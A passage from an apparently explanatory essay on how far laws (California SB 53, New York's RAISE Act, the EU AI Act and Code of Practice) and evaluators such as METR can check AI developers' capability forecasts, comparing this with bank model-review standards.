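The law gives reviewers little extra power, and neither California's Senate Bill 53 nor New York's RAISE Act obliges a developer to let an outsider rerun its forecast or risk model. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer can comply without involving any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that picks the most reassuring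 of several defensible elasticities may not be breaking that rule. It requires developers to report only a narrow range of incidents, and Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union comes closest. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. These outsiders test the model, not the company's forecast. Separately, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access to source code if necessary. The Commission could perhaps use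 these powers to obtain the data behind a forecast and have experts rerun the forecast, but a reviewer such as METR can't invoke them.

Some proposed American federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues. Whether an audit covers the capability forecast depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy might well have passed Anthropic's February determination despite the faults in its survey. To find those faults, the auditor would need a mandate to examine the reasoning and a right to see the raw answers.

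OpenAI also connects its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a lawsuit has more force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face breach and dozens of other incidents. If the case goes far enough, the state can use the court to compel OpenAI to hand over internal documents, possibly including forecasts, and have its own experts analyse them. This would be slow and would happen only after the harm.

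### The banking standard

In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told American banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. The regulators said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. They replaced the guidance in 2026, but those three conditions are still a good test of a review. They don't guarantee a good result, since the guidance was already in force when JPMorgan's reviewers approved its faulty risk model in 2012.

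METR has better incentives than a paid consultant, though its need for access weakens them. It is highly competent on questions about research speed but says it lacks expertise in fields such as biological weapons. It is weakest on influence, because it can publish a disagreement but can't delay a release or a training run. By contrast, a bank examiner has a legal right to the bank's records, and regulators can make a bank hold more capital if its models are unsound. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

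Publication can still have some effect. Five days after METR published its doubts about the July models, Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold. METR may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic's first filing had already pointed to that conclusion, and METR published its doubts 113 days after the date they concerned. Anthropic could give its reviewers more influence by sending them each determination before acting on it and committing to publish a written answer whenever they disagree.
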